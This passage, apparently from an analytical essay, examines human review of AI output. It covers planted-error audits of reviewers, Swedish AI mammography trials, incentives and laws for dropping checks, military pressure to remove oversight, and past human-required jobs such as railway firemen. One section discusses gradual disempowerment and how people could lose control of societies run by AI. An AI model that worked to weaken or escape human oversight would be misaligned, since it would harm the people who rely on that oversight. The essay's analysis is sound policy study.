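Yin and colleagues propose that the firm deliberately plant errors in a few of the AI's outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus for correcting one. If it does this in 2% of cases, a bonus of $62.50 is enough to make careful checking worthwhile in the example above. The expected cost is about $1 a case, however reliable the AI becomes. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them. Yin and colleagues designed the method for tasks like labelling data, where a planted error that gets through does little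 harm. A pharmacy would have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Human review with AI can work well, and the best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this method or to one that used AI. The AI gave each image a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists look for signs of cancer.

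Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard method. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Sánchez reports that AI reduced reading work by 44%, to about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two. AI support therefore reduced the work of the human check while improving the screening result.

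The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more cancers appearing between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group. This showed that AI was not substantially worse on this measure, but the difference was too small to show that it was better. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

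The trial also didn't test removing the human, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It compared one or two radiologists using AI with two working without it. The results can't show how many of the cancers the AI would have found alone, or how many of its mistakes the radiologists corrected.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to answering that. Two radiologists and an AI system assessed the same mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone detected 0.98 times as many. The uncertainty range for AI alone was 0.93 to 1.04, so it may have been slightly worse or slightly better. This weakens the case for requiring a radiologist to read every image. But people still had a role after the first reading. *AI software as a third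 reader in breast cancer screening* describes how images that the AI flagged went to a meeting of radiologists.

Automation has gone further in checking people with diabetes for eye disease. In a 900-person trial described in Sánchez's review, an AI system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, with no specialist reading the images. Both rates met the targets agreed with the FDA, the American medical regulator.

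Screening is an unusually good setting for human review. The question is narrow, and doctors eventually learn most of the answers. Radiologists are also used to looking for something rare, since only about five or six in every 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that human review is much less dependable for general-purpose AI in policing, because there is often no agreed standard for a correct answer. An AI summary of a witness statement can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out a detail that matters. An officer would have to read the whole statement to notice the omission, which would take away much of the time saved.

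### Fewer checks, done properly

One careful check can take less time and catch more mistakes than ten hurried ones. In the ten-step example, the AI makes at least one mistake in 18% of cases. If the reviewer spends five minutes on a single check at the end and catches 80% of faulty results, about 4% of the cases she approves are still wrong. If she spends 47 seconds checking each step and catches only 20% of mistakes each time, about 15% are wrong. Those catch rates are guesses, and some early mistakes would be harder to see at the end. Even so, a rule that requires more checks than reviewers have time for could easily make the results worse.

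The single check should come before any step that nobody can undo, even if it interrupts a chain of steps. Other steps can run without approval if the AI can easily repeat them.

Firms can also save reviewers' time for the cases most likely to be wrong, as the Swedish trial did with its second radiologist. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) tests a similar approach on records from a real business process, sending a step to a person only when the software is unsure what should happen next. Referring more steps raises the share of cases that finish safely but adds human work. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) applies the idea within a single case. In AI-assisted peer review, it selects which aspects of a paper a person should score and leaves the rest to the AI.

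Both approaches depend on the AI's uncertainty reliably predicting its mistakes. A confident error would never reach a reviewer, so a firm should also send her some cases at random. On important cases, she could record her own opinion before seeing the AI's. ScreenTrustCAD kept its radiologists from seeing the AI's results, so the AI couldn't influence them. Forming an opinion first takes as long as doing the work without AI, so it is feasible only for a small share of cases, but it also gives the reviewer practice.

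Planting errors in cases would show how often reviewers catch them. A firm that handled 60 cases a day and planted errors in 2% of them would have planted about 100 after four months. If reviewers caught 80 of those, the firm would know their catch rate to within about eight percentage points. A regulator could ask for the catch rate as well as the name of the person who approved each case.

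## What pushes firms and states to remove the human?

A check that catches errors can cost a firm more than it saves the firm, even when it benefits society. Suppose a company uses AI to handle cases, and without a check one case in 100,000 ends in a mistake that costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $20 per case, which a $5 check would prevent. But only one victim in ten can prove what went wrong and win damages, so without the check the company expects to pay only $2 per case. Dropping the check therefore saves the company $3 per case, while society loses $15.

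Liability law can change this. If courts presumed that the company was at fault unless it showed that someone had checked the case, perhaps half the victims would win. The company would then expect to pay $10 a case, so it would keep the check. The check would break even if one victim in four won. But a company with only $400,000 to lose can't pay $2 million in damages. Even if every victim won, its mistakes would cost it an average of $4 a case, and it would still drop the check.

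Compulsory insurance solves that problem, because the insurer has the $2 million. If every victim could win, the insurer would charge about $20 a case to a company that didn't check and much less to one that did. But it has to be able to tell the two companies apart. If it charges both the same premium, a company that drops the check saves the full $5.

Customers may also pay for checking if they are the likely victims and understand the risk, and an extra $3 from each is enough to make the company keep the check. But customers usually can't see whether anyone read their file, and a rival can advertise a "human review" that takes four seconds. They also have little reason to pay if the victim is someone else, such as a cyclist hit by a self-driving lorry.

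The $20 of harm that each check prevents will shrink as AI improves. If a check costs $5 and the company bears a tenth of the harm, the company stops checking when a check prevents less than $50 of harm, but society benefits until it prevents less than $5. If the AI's error rate halves every year, the company stops more than three years too early. Once a check prevents less than $5 of harm, the company is right to skip it, and a rule requiring it would waste money.

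### Cheap to automate, expensive to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this problem to the whole economy. They compare two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

reviewer's wage × time until a mistake shows ÷ reviewer's experience.

A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years to show up. Catalini and colleagues count that delay as a cost because whoever approved the work is responsible for it in the meantime. Firms automate a task when AI costs less than a worker. They verify the result when checking it costs less than their verification budget, which depends on how much of the harm they would bear. If a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, firms use AI anyway and nobody checks its work, a situation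 Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

Experienced reviewers work faster, but they also earn more. If doubling a reviewer's experience raises her wage 2.3-fold, each check becomes 15% more expensive.

Experience may also become scarcer, because junior staff learn by doing the routine work that AI is taking over. In the model, the stock of experience eventually settles at

(hands-on work + simulated practice) ÷ rate at which experience fades.

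If hands-on work falls by 80% and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls by 80% too, and verification costs five times as much. If existing experience fades by a hypothetical 10% a year, the cost of verification doubles in about ten years. Experts speed this up when they sell their corrections as training data. Each expert might prefer that nobody sold them, but if one refuses, a firm can hire another.

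Catalini and colleagues derive some of these results and assume others. They prove that as computing power grows without limit, AI becomes cheaper than people at every task in the model, but people can still afford to verify only some of those tasks. They also prove that a firm verifies too little if it bears only part of the harm. In the simplest case, where the cost of verifying rises with the square of the effort and each unit of effort is equally useful, a firm that bears a tenth of the harm puts in a tenth of the ideal effort.

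But they assume that more computing power doesn't make human verification cheaper. They let AI check other AI at low cost, but assume that the two share blind spots and that the resulting penalty is large, without measuring it. They also assume that juniors lose work as AI improves, citing Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who in 2025 found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. This finding fits the assumption but doesn't show that the supply of future reviewers has fallen.

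*In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), MIT Sloan's summary of the paper, describes the time a person needs to check AI's work as "fixed by biology". But in the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI saved radiologists time and helped them find more cancers. The forecast that verification will keep getting more expensive is most convincing for work whose mistakes take years to appear. The argument that firms check too little when others bear the harm doesn't depend on that forecast.

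### Rules that stop at the border

A law can solve the single firm's problem by requiring the check from all its competitors, but only if they are within the law's reach. Suppose engineering firms worldwide sell AI-drafted designs for $20, and one country makes its own firms add a $5 check. Their customers can order from abroad and receive the designs by email the same day. If a staffing rule raises the price of a hospital stay by the same 25%, patients will complain, but they can't hire a nurse abroad to watch them overnight. Both industries may lobby against their rules, but only the engineering firms can credibly threaten to leave. Software firms can leave most easily because they have no heavy equipment to move or abandon.

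Governments can reduce this pressure by applying a rule to everything sold in the country, wherever the seller is. The EU's AI Act does this for AI systems. But a European manufacturer that uses AI to hire staff still has to follow the Act, while its competitors abroad don't. Such rules are also hard to enforce when they concern how people work. An inspector who crash-tests an imported car can't easily find out whether an engineer in another country read the design.

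Governments have recently loosened several requirements, often citing competition or innovation. In June 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which include human oversight. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to systems built into products from August 2028. In its press release *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU calls the change a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

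Competition was not the only reason for the delay. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) says the delay will help ensure that technical standards are ready before the rules apply. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) stresses that the change is neither a suspension of the Act nor wholesale deregulation. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says Brussels has only gained time.

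Britain now lets firms fully automate more of their significant decisions about people. Firms must tell the person, let them challenge the decision and provide human intervention on request, according to *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a guide for businesses. If a review costs $5 and 2% of people ask for one, reviews cost an average of 10 cents per decision. The employment law firm Littler says the change makes automated decisions significantly easier for employers in Britain than in the EU. But trade limited the reform. Mondaq's *UK data protection and privacy reform goes live* reports that Britain held back from a more sweeping overhaul to keep its EU "adequacy" status, which lets personal data flow freely from the EU.

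Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law in May 2026, after growing concerns about overregulation. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the same concerns to the EU's delay and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. The new law still gives people a right to human review in some cases, but EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that it exempts many industries.

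These cases show that governments use competition as an argument, but not that competition forced them to act. Foreign competition also can't explain everything the EU postponed, because the delay covers uses such as border control, where travellers can't switch to a foreign provider. When one law covers many uses of AI, pressure from exporters may weaken it for local services too. But several American states have required a human to review rejections by health insurers, which face little foreign competition.

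### When the rival is an army

Military checkpoints face the strongest pressure, because no government stands above the rivals and can bind them all. Catalini and colleagues represent a state's security as

its own AI capability − ψ × its rival's capability,

where ψ measures how strongly the two compete. They conclude that each state will cut safety to the minimum to gain speed. But the formula gives safety no value, so they have largely assumed the result. A fairer version would include the cost of accidents. Suppose removing people from military decisions gives a state 10 points of capability but costs it 4 points in accidents, and ψ is 1. Its security is then:

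| | Rival keeps people | Rival removes people |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps people | 0 | −10 |
| State removes people | +6 | −4 |

A state gains six points by removing human oversight, whatever its rival does. If both remove it, each scores −4, which is worse than if neither had. Each state would keep oversight out of self-interest only if accidents took away more than 10 points. Accident losses that large may help explain why the American and Chinese presidents could agree in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

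The faster a weapon must respond, the more a military gains by removing people. A missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away at 700 metres a second arrives in 36 seconds, which leaves an officer little time to study a screen. Secrecy also makes an agreement to require human approval harder to enforce. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a weapon's software waits for approval, and an army could change that setting in minutes.

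*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes that each country insist on its adversaries keeping human control, even if it doesn't trust the humans. This could appeal to both sides because, in the table, a state is always 10 points better off if its rival keeps people. The paper also argues that human control helped to prevent nuclear war, sometimes through disobedience, and asks whether military AI would allow such disobedience. The proposal gives rivals something to trade, but each would still need a way to check that the other was complying.

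### Could people lose control altogether?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that pressures like these could eventually leave people with no real influence over their societies, even if no AI system tries to seize power. They believe economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people to work, spend and pay taxes. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A government that relies on income tax needs healthy, cooperative workers, but it would have less reason to care what they want if it relied on taxes from AI companies instead.

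People can also push back with votes, strikes and boycotts, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these to weaken as people's labour and spending matter less. Companies that keep strict human oversight would be outcompeted by those that don't, which could then use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. People couldn't then rely on the state to protect their economic power, because losing it would already have weakened their influence over the state.

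The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would lose their wages, but some would still own the machines. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners, and if they did earn something, governments could tax it. A few people ending up with most of the power is therefore more likely than everyone losing it. Those few would have AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power, and they would be a small enough group to reach an agreement. This argument assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. The post's guess is that, in that case, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good for people, and that they could deal with problems as they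 appeared.

The point about ownership is strong, and Kulveit and colleagues don't show why owners would lose control of aligned machines. But it gives little reassurance to people who own nothing. And an AI system that faithfully serves "the company" or "the state" may not serve any particular person in it.

Waiting for problems to appear is less convincing for human checkpoints, because people may not be able to restore them once they are removed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic way to regain their influence, which excludes mere dependence or temporary delegation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. By these standards, a country that stops requiring doctors to approve prescription renewals has given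 up little if its legislature can bring the rule back and its doctors still know how to do the work. If the country has also stopped training doctors to do this work, restoring the check could take ten years.

### Who wants to keep the human?

The hundred million prescription checks in the earlier example would cost $500 million a year, or about $1.50 per American. At two minutes a check, they would provide full-time work for about 1,850 doctors, paying each $270,000 a year. Few patients would campaign to save $1.50, but the doctors would have strong reason to defend their income. The two sides would be more evenly matched if one software company could collect most of the $500 million by replacing the doctors.

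Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose bargaining power as AI offers employers an alternative to their members. A checkpoint where the law requires a human is an exception, because a strike there can still stop all the work around it. If a port runs with only 20 workers, all required by law, those 20 have more power than 2,000 dockers whom machines could replace. The union therefore has a strong reason to defend the rule, and the port's owner has an equally strong reason to fight it.

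Licensed professions know more than most people about what can go wrong, but they also earn money from the rules they defend. Utah's medical licensing board raised real risks when it asked the state to halt the Doctronic pilot, and its objections would deserve an answer even if every member had a financial interest. One test of whether a group is defending oversight or only jobs is to offer it a rule that keeps the protection but requires fewer of its members. Doctors might let pharmacists approve simple renewals, or agree to publish how many planted errors each reviewer catches. A group that rejects every such offer without explaining what protection would be lost is probably defending jobs.

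Even then, the public may benefit, because rules that protect jobs can keep skilled people in practice, and those people have a reason to report a firm that skips its checks. But a contract that keeps someone employed without giving her time to read the files protects only her job.

Courts respond to harm whether or not anyone's job is at stake. They work best when the harm is large and falls on one person. Someone with a $2 million injury can find a lawyer, but 100,000 people who lose $20 each usually can't unless they sue together, though the total is the same. Legislators can also bar people from suing. EPIC notes that under Colorado's new law, only the attorney general can take a company to court.

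Voters can quickly bring back a human checkpoint after a widely reported death, even if the machine was safer than the person it replaced. They are much less likely to notice a checkpoint that prevents deaths, and they dislike waiting twelve hours for a prescription. They therefore tend to support checkpoints where mistakes are visible and delays are short.

Some firms want to keep a human reviewer. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete by guaranteeing their results and paying for any mistakes. Such a company has a commercial reason to provide real oversight, because it loses money whenever a reviewer misses an error. But Catalini and colleagues warn that the best reviewers may end up at a few large firms that can afford the risk. A company that bears little of the harm may want a reviewer mainly to have someone to blame. It could support a review requirement for years without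 giving the reviewer enough time to read each case.

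## What happened to earlier laws that required a human?

Long before AI, governments and unions required people to accompany machines on roads, on railways, in airliners and at fuel pumps. Some of these jobs lasted for decades after machines had taken over most of the work. The cost models predict that such requirements will last in small, local trades and fall where they raise the cost of an input that many industries use, such as rail freight. Four well-documented cases only partly fit this prediction.

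### A man walking ahead

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 required at least three people to operate any steam engine on a public road, and a fourth if it pulled more than two wagons. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards in front with a red flag, warn anyone riding or driving a horse, and signal to the engine's driver, according to the clauses quoted in Mental Floss's *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*.

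The Act also limited engines to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. A person can walk at those speeds, so the walker added a wage to each journey but hardly slowed it. Abolishing the walker while keeping the speed limit would therefore not have made journeys faster.

In 1878 Parliament cut the distance to 20 yards and required the walker to help with horses when necessary. It dropped the national requirement for a flag, but local authorities could still insist on one. According to Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023), a local history, Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz engines, had his young son carry an inch of red ribbon tied to a pencil as a flag. The police were furious, but the Act didn't specify the flag's size.

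For car owners, the lost speed was a much greater burden than the walker's wage. A car that could do 12 miles an hour took three hours to cover that distance behind a walker, which removed most of the point of owning one. In 1896, 31 years after the original Act, Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from both the walker and the old speed limits, according to the encyclopedia article *Locomotive Acts*. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* instead required them to carry a lamp at night and a bell or another warning instrument.

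Restrictions on heavier engines lasted longer. In 1916 a barrister writing in the trade magazine Commercial Motor still listed the 1865 and 1878 Acts among the main laws on locomotives weighing more than five tons. He complained that people continually had to check which sections were still in force.

### Firemen without a fire

On a steam locomotive, the fireman tended the boiler fire. Diesels have no such fire, and some American railways ran them in their yards without firemen in the 1920s. But in 1937 the firemen's union won a national agreement that put a fireman on almost every diesel.

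Emergency Board No. 208's *Report to the President* (1985), from a panel that investigated the dispute much later, gives the railways' explanation of why they had agreed to require a fireman on diesels. They owned 218 diesels in 1937, compared with 43,624 steam locomotives, so the requirement covered about 0.5% of the total. Six of the nine railways on the negotiating committee had no diesels at all. In 1950, after a six-day strike in which the union demanded a second fireman on some diesels, a new agreement still required only one.

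By the end of the 1950s, diesels had replaced steam, and the same promise covered tens of thousands of jobs. The railways were also losing business to lorries, barges and pipelines. They claimed that firemen and other unneeded workers cost them $600 million a year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963). That would have been about 6% of their roughly $9.5 billion revenue, but the figure came from one side of a labour dispute. At a hypothetical $7,000 a year each, the 33,000 firemen on freight and yard diesels alone would have cost $231 million, or 2.4% of revenue.

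The two sides disagreed less about safety than their publicity suggested. Emergency Board No. 154's *Report to the President* (1963) describes how firemen on freight diesels watched the left side of the track, looked for faults, and passed signals to the engineer, who drove the train. The railways accepted that most of this work was necessary, but said the other crew members could do it. They also accepted firemen on passenger trains, which had only two people in the cab. The unions hinted that a significant number of jobs could go, for example on yard engines in daylight. That left a narrower dispute over which trains needed a third person in the cab.

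A Canadian royal commission found firemen unnecessary on freight and yard diesels, and the union there then agreed to trains without them. In the United States, a presidential commission studied the question for 13 months, heard 96 days of evidence and reached much the same conclusion in February 1962. The unions rejected it, and by the following spring the country faced a strike that would have closed 92% of its railway mileage.

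Congress then forced the two sides into arbitration, the first time it had done so in peacetime, according to Time. In November 1963 the arbitrators ruled that almost all the freight and yard firemen were "not necessary", though they let the union keep a tenth of the jobs in each district. They also rejected the charge that firemen did nothing. About 5,000 of the jobs still remained in 1985, when another presidential panel recommended ending them by attrition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*.

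Several states also had their own crew laws. From 1907 Arkansas required six people, including a fireman, on freight trains of more than 25 cars if the railway's line was longer than 50 miles. Voters decisively rejected repeal of the state's crew laws in 1958, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld them in 1968. The railways argued that the laws did nothing for safety, but the Court noted that accidents had risen from 1964 to 1966, while crews were shrinking. That doesn't show that smaller crews caused the accidents, and the trial judge found the statistics unsatisfactory either way. The Court held that legislators, not judges, should decide how much to pay for a little more safety.

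Arkansas's 1907 law covered ten of the 11 railways that crossed the state's borders, but its mileage limit exempted all 17 that operated only within the state. Arkansas could therefore keep the jobs while customers in other states helped pay for them.

### The third seat in the cockpit

After a series of crashes in 1947, American regulators required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners over 80,000 pounds. Pilots had complained that two people had too much to watch. The two-engine DC-3 had 188 instruments, switches and other items that needed attention, and the four-engine DC-6 had 445. The Lockheed Constellation had 629, but its engineer had his own panel and looked after 395 of them, which left 234 for the pilots.

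Nick Komons, historian of the American aviation regulator, the FAA, argues in *How Many Pilots?* (1981) that the flight engineer rule was arbitrary. None of the crashes happened because an engineer was missing. Most involved the DC-4, which at 73,000 pounds was too light for the rule to apply. The DC-6 needed an engineer, but its cockpit had no station for one, so he sat in a spare seat where he couldn't reach the controls. Regulators said he would still provide an extra pair of eyes. Komons was writing for an agency that the pilots' union had just spent years attacking, but the aircraft weights and cockpit layouts support his argument.

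In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a test of how much work each cockpit involved. Automation had taken over much of the flight engineer's job, and two years later the agency approved the Boeing 737 for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association still won a third pilot on several airlines' 737s through arbitration. That pilot sat in a seat reserved for FAA inspectors, who could claim it without notice, so airlines couldn't give him any essential duties.

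A third pilot could cost an airline up to $200,000 a year for each jet, according to the second part of Komons's history for the FAA (1981). If, for illustration, a 737 made eight flights a day with 80 passengers on each, all paying a $70 fare, $200,000 would come to about 86 cents a passenger, or a little over 1% of the fare.

In 1981 President Reagan asked three aviation experts to decide whether two people were enough to fly a passenger jet. The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) compared ten years of accidents on American passenger jets with two- and three-person crews. Accidents in which investigators named the crew as a cause or factor occurred 1.46 times per million departures with two people and 1.73 times with three. Per million flying hours, the rate was higher with two people (1.58) than with three (0.96). Neither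 difference was statistically significant. The two groups also flew different aircraft and routes, so even a significant difference might have had little to do with the third person.

Other evidence seemed to favour a third crew member. When three-person crews reported spotting another aircraft in time to avoid a collision, the third person saw it first in 37% of cases. But if three people look equally hard, each should be first about a third of the time, and nobody knows how often the pilots would have seen the aircraft a moment later. Two-person crews also reported straying from their assigned altitude more often, though the reports were voluntary and the experts had to infer the size of many crews. McLucas and colleagues concluded that two people were at least as safe as three in aircraft designed for two.

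By then most airlines had removed the third pilot from their 737s. Piedmont had offered its pilots higher pay and shorter hours, and Wien, an Alaskan airline, had endured a 21-month strike. United's pilots gave up the third seat in August 1981, a month after the experts reported. Competition had increased since Congress deregulated air fares and routes in 1978, and an official of their union said the extra person put the airline in a "very unfavorable competitive position".

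Under union pressure, Eastern Air Lines at first agreed to a third crew member on the new Boeing 757, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. The dispute is now over whether airliners need a second pilot. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* calls two pilots on the flight deck the most important safety feature of an airliner.

### Who may pump fuel

In the late 1940s Irving Reingold opened a self-service petrol station in Hackensack, New Jersey, and undercut his rivals. Someone shot at the station to try to intimidate him, according to Monmouth University's *The Pumping Predicament*. When that failed, his competitors campaigned for a ban on self-service. New Jersey passed one in 1949, and Oregon did the same in 1951.

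Supporters of the bans cited fire safety and jobs. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) accepts that the safety concern may have been justified, because pumps were then harder to use and more dangerous. The New Jersey rules define an attendant as someone who pumps fuel and stops other people from pumping it.

Johnson and Romeo (2000), in *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market*, count 23 states with bans on self-service gasoline in 1968 but only two, New Jersey and Oregon, by 1992. By then, drivers nationwide bought nearly 80% of their fuel at self-service pumps. Pumps had become safer, and drivers could pay at them by card. Oregon relaxed its ban in rural areas from 2018 and repealed it in 2023. New Jersey is now the only state that requires an attendant.

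Oregon's first step, which let drivers pump their own fuel only in counties with fewer than 40,000 people, allowed an unusually good test of what attendants cost. The economist Vitor Melo used GasBuddy's daily price reports to compare price changes between 2016 and 2019 in counties with and without self-service. Reason's *Study* reports that self-service lowered prices by 4.4 cents a gallon, about 1.5% of a $3 price. The Oregon Office of Economic Analysis' *Self Service Gas and Taxes* (2012) had estimated the cost of attendants at 3 to 5 cents. The similar results are reassuring but may be partly luck, because the earlier estimate simply compared Oregon with neighbouring Washington.

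In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Melo puts the saving at about $90 a year for a household with three drivers, or $30 per driver. The saving would probably be larger in New Jersey, where wages are higher. Johnson and Romeo found that the bans also slowed the spread of stations with convenience stores, a drawback that pump prices don't reflect.

Not every economist opposes the bans. Scott (2007), in *Fill'er Up*, asked whether they could bring social benefits without raising prices, and judged that they made good sense. Melo's later evidence suggests that they do raise prices, but $30 a year may be a fair price for having someone else pump the fuel. Econlife's *Full Service Gasoline Stations* (2026) describes its writer's panic on reading that New Jersey had lifted its ban, and her relief when she noticed the date was 1 April. Most of the world's population lives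 in countries that ban self-service fuel, according to Melo's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Poor New Jersey the benefits of self-service gasoline* (2022), so the state is less unusual than it looks from the rest of America.

### Did the expensive rules fall?

The costs in the table are rough, and those for firemen and pilots rest on the assumptions above.

| Person required | Period | Cost as a share of price | Outcome |
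|---|---|---|---|
| Walker ahead of light road vehicles | 1865–1896 | Unknown | Parliament required a bell instead |
| Fireman on freight and yard diesels | From 1937, phased out after 1963 | 2.4% | Congress imposed arbitration |
| Third pilot on United's 737s | 1968–1981 | About 1% | Pilots gave up the seat |
| Fuel attendant in Oregon | 1951–2023 | 1.5% | State repealed the ban in stages |
| Fuel attendant in New Jersey | Since 1949 | Probably at least 1.5% | Still required |

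The timing of the railway dispute fits the models well. The requirement cost almost nothing when there were 218 diesels. The railways began to fight it seriously only after diesels had replaced steam, when it cost far more even though a fireman's duties on a diesel had hardly changed. The outcome also fits, since many industries used rail freight and the firemen eventually went.

But the cost to the whole economy can't have decided these disputes, because it was always small. On the figures above, diesel firemen cost about 0.04% of American GDP in 1963. Even the railways' own figure of $600 million was less than 0.1%. New Jersey's drivers buy roughly four billion gallons of gas a year, so at 4.4 cents a gallon the state's attendants cost about $176 million, or 0.02% of its economy.

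The pressure on individual firms was much greater. A railway that raised its prices by 2% could lose customers to lorries, and an airline with three pilots had to compete with airlines that had two. In New Jersey every station has to employ attendants, so none loses business to a cheaper self-service station nearby. Firms have most reason to fight a requirement when their customers can go elsewhere, even though it does the economy most harm when buyers have no alternative. The models are designed to measure the harm to the economy, but whether these rules lasted depended more on the threat to firms.

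The rule that someone had to walk ahead of a motor vehicle fits poorly with predictions based on an industry's size. Hardly anyone in Britain owned a car in 1896, so the industry's Domar weight was close to zero, and by Hulten's theorem the cost of the rule would have been close to zero too. But the main cost was the car journeys the rule prevented, and Parliament removed it for cars while keeping more of the old law for heavy engines, which already had an established trade.

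Politics explains most of the differences between places. Fuel retailing is as local in the 22 states that repealed their bans on self-service as it is in New Jersey, and attendants did much the same work in all of them. Being local may allow a rule to survive, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Canadian railways dropped firemen after one inquiry, while American railways needed several inquiries, an Act of Congress and more than 20 years. The trains and the work were similar in both countries, so the difference probably came from the unions and the governments.

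Four cases can't establish a general rule, and these are famous partly because they came to look absurd. A requirement that prevented accidents for 50 years would attract less attention. Most of these workers also did little overseeing. A fuel attendant does a task for the customer, and the man with the flag warned other people about the machine. Firemen and third pilots came closer, since they watched for things the driver or the other pilots might miss. But none of these workers had to judge whether a machine's decision was right, as a doctor does when she reviews an AI-drafted prescription.

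The railways and airlines removed people by buying them out, a method that is easier to apply to AI. The 1963 arbitrators let firemen with two to ten years' service keep their jobs until the railway offered them comparable work, with their earnings guaranteed for five years. Piedmont paid its remaining pilots more. These deals were fair to workers who had built their lives around the job, and the accident figures suggest that airline passengers lost little or no safety. But a firm could make the same offer to reviewers whose checks do prevent harm. They would receive the money, while the patients or passengers they protected would have no say in the deal.

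## Which of today's requirements are holding?

In April 2026 California began to let heavy lorries run without drivers. In August a federal appeals court upheld a rule requiring most American trains to carry at least two people. Lorries and trains compete for much of the same freight, so freight's place in the production network can't be why the driver requirement fell and the crew requirement held.

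A requirement can also stay in force while the person it requires does less and less. A doctor who once approved every prescription may end up reading one in twenty, and ten people in an office may oversee a thousand driverless taxis. Whether a requirement is holding therefore depends on what the human still does, as well as on whether the rule is still law.

### Lorries without drivers

Until 28 April this year, California barred self-driving vehicles with a loaded weight rating above 10,000 pounds, so every heavy lorry needed a driver. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has now lifted that ban. Before a manufacturer can apply to operate lorries commercially, it must test them for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then for another 500,000 without one, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*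 (2026). For cars, each phase is 50,000 miles.

Companies have to drive only 100,000 miles of each testing phase in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators. Twenty lorries each covering 600 miles a day would finish a phase in six weeks, after about 500,000 miles in total. A well-funded company therefore needs a safety driver for only a short stage of testing. Lorries that carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversized loads or household removals still need a driver.

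Removing the driver from a lorry would save a lot. If a driver costs $35 an hour, she adds about $320 to a 500-mile trip at 55 miles an hour. A driverless lorry could also keep moving during the ten hours she would have to rest.

*Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak, which develop self-driving lorries, were among the first companies permitted to test in California. The industry says its lorries will save lives and ease a shortage of drivers, while critics say they will endanger other road users and destroy jobs. The drivers' union has sued to overturn the new rules, as CBS News reports in *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*. Unions had already turned to the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed at least one bill to restrict driverless lorries, according to FreightWaves'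 *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*.

States are writing these rules without federal ones to follow, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026). *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes a federal plan to take automated vehicles beyond limited deployments. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is also drafting safety requirements for how such vehicles behave on the road. Such requirements set a standard for the vehicle and don't require a person in the cab.

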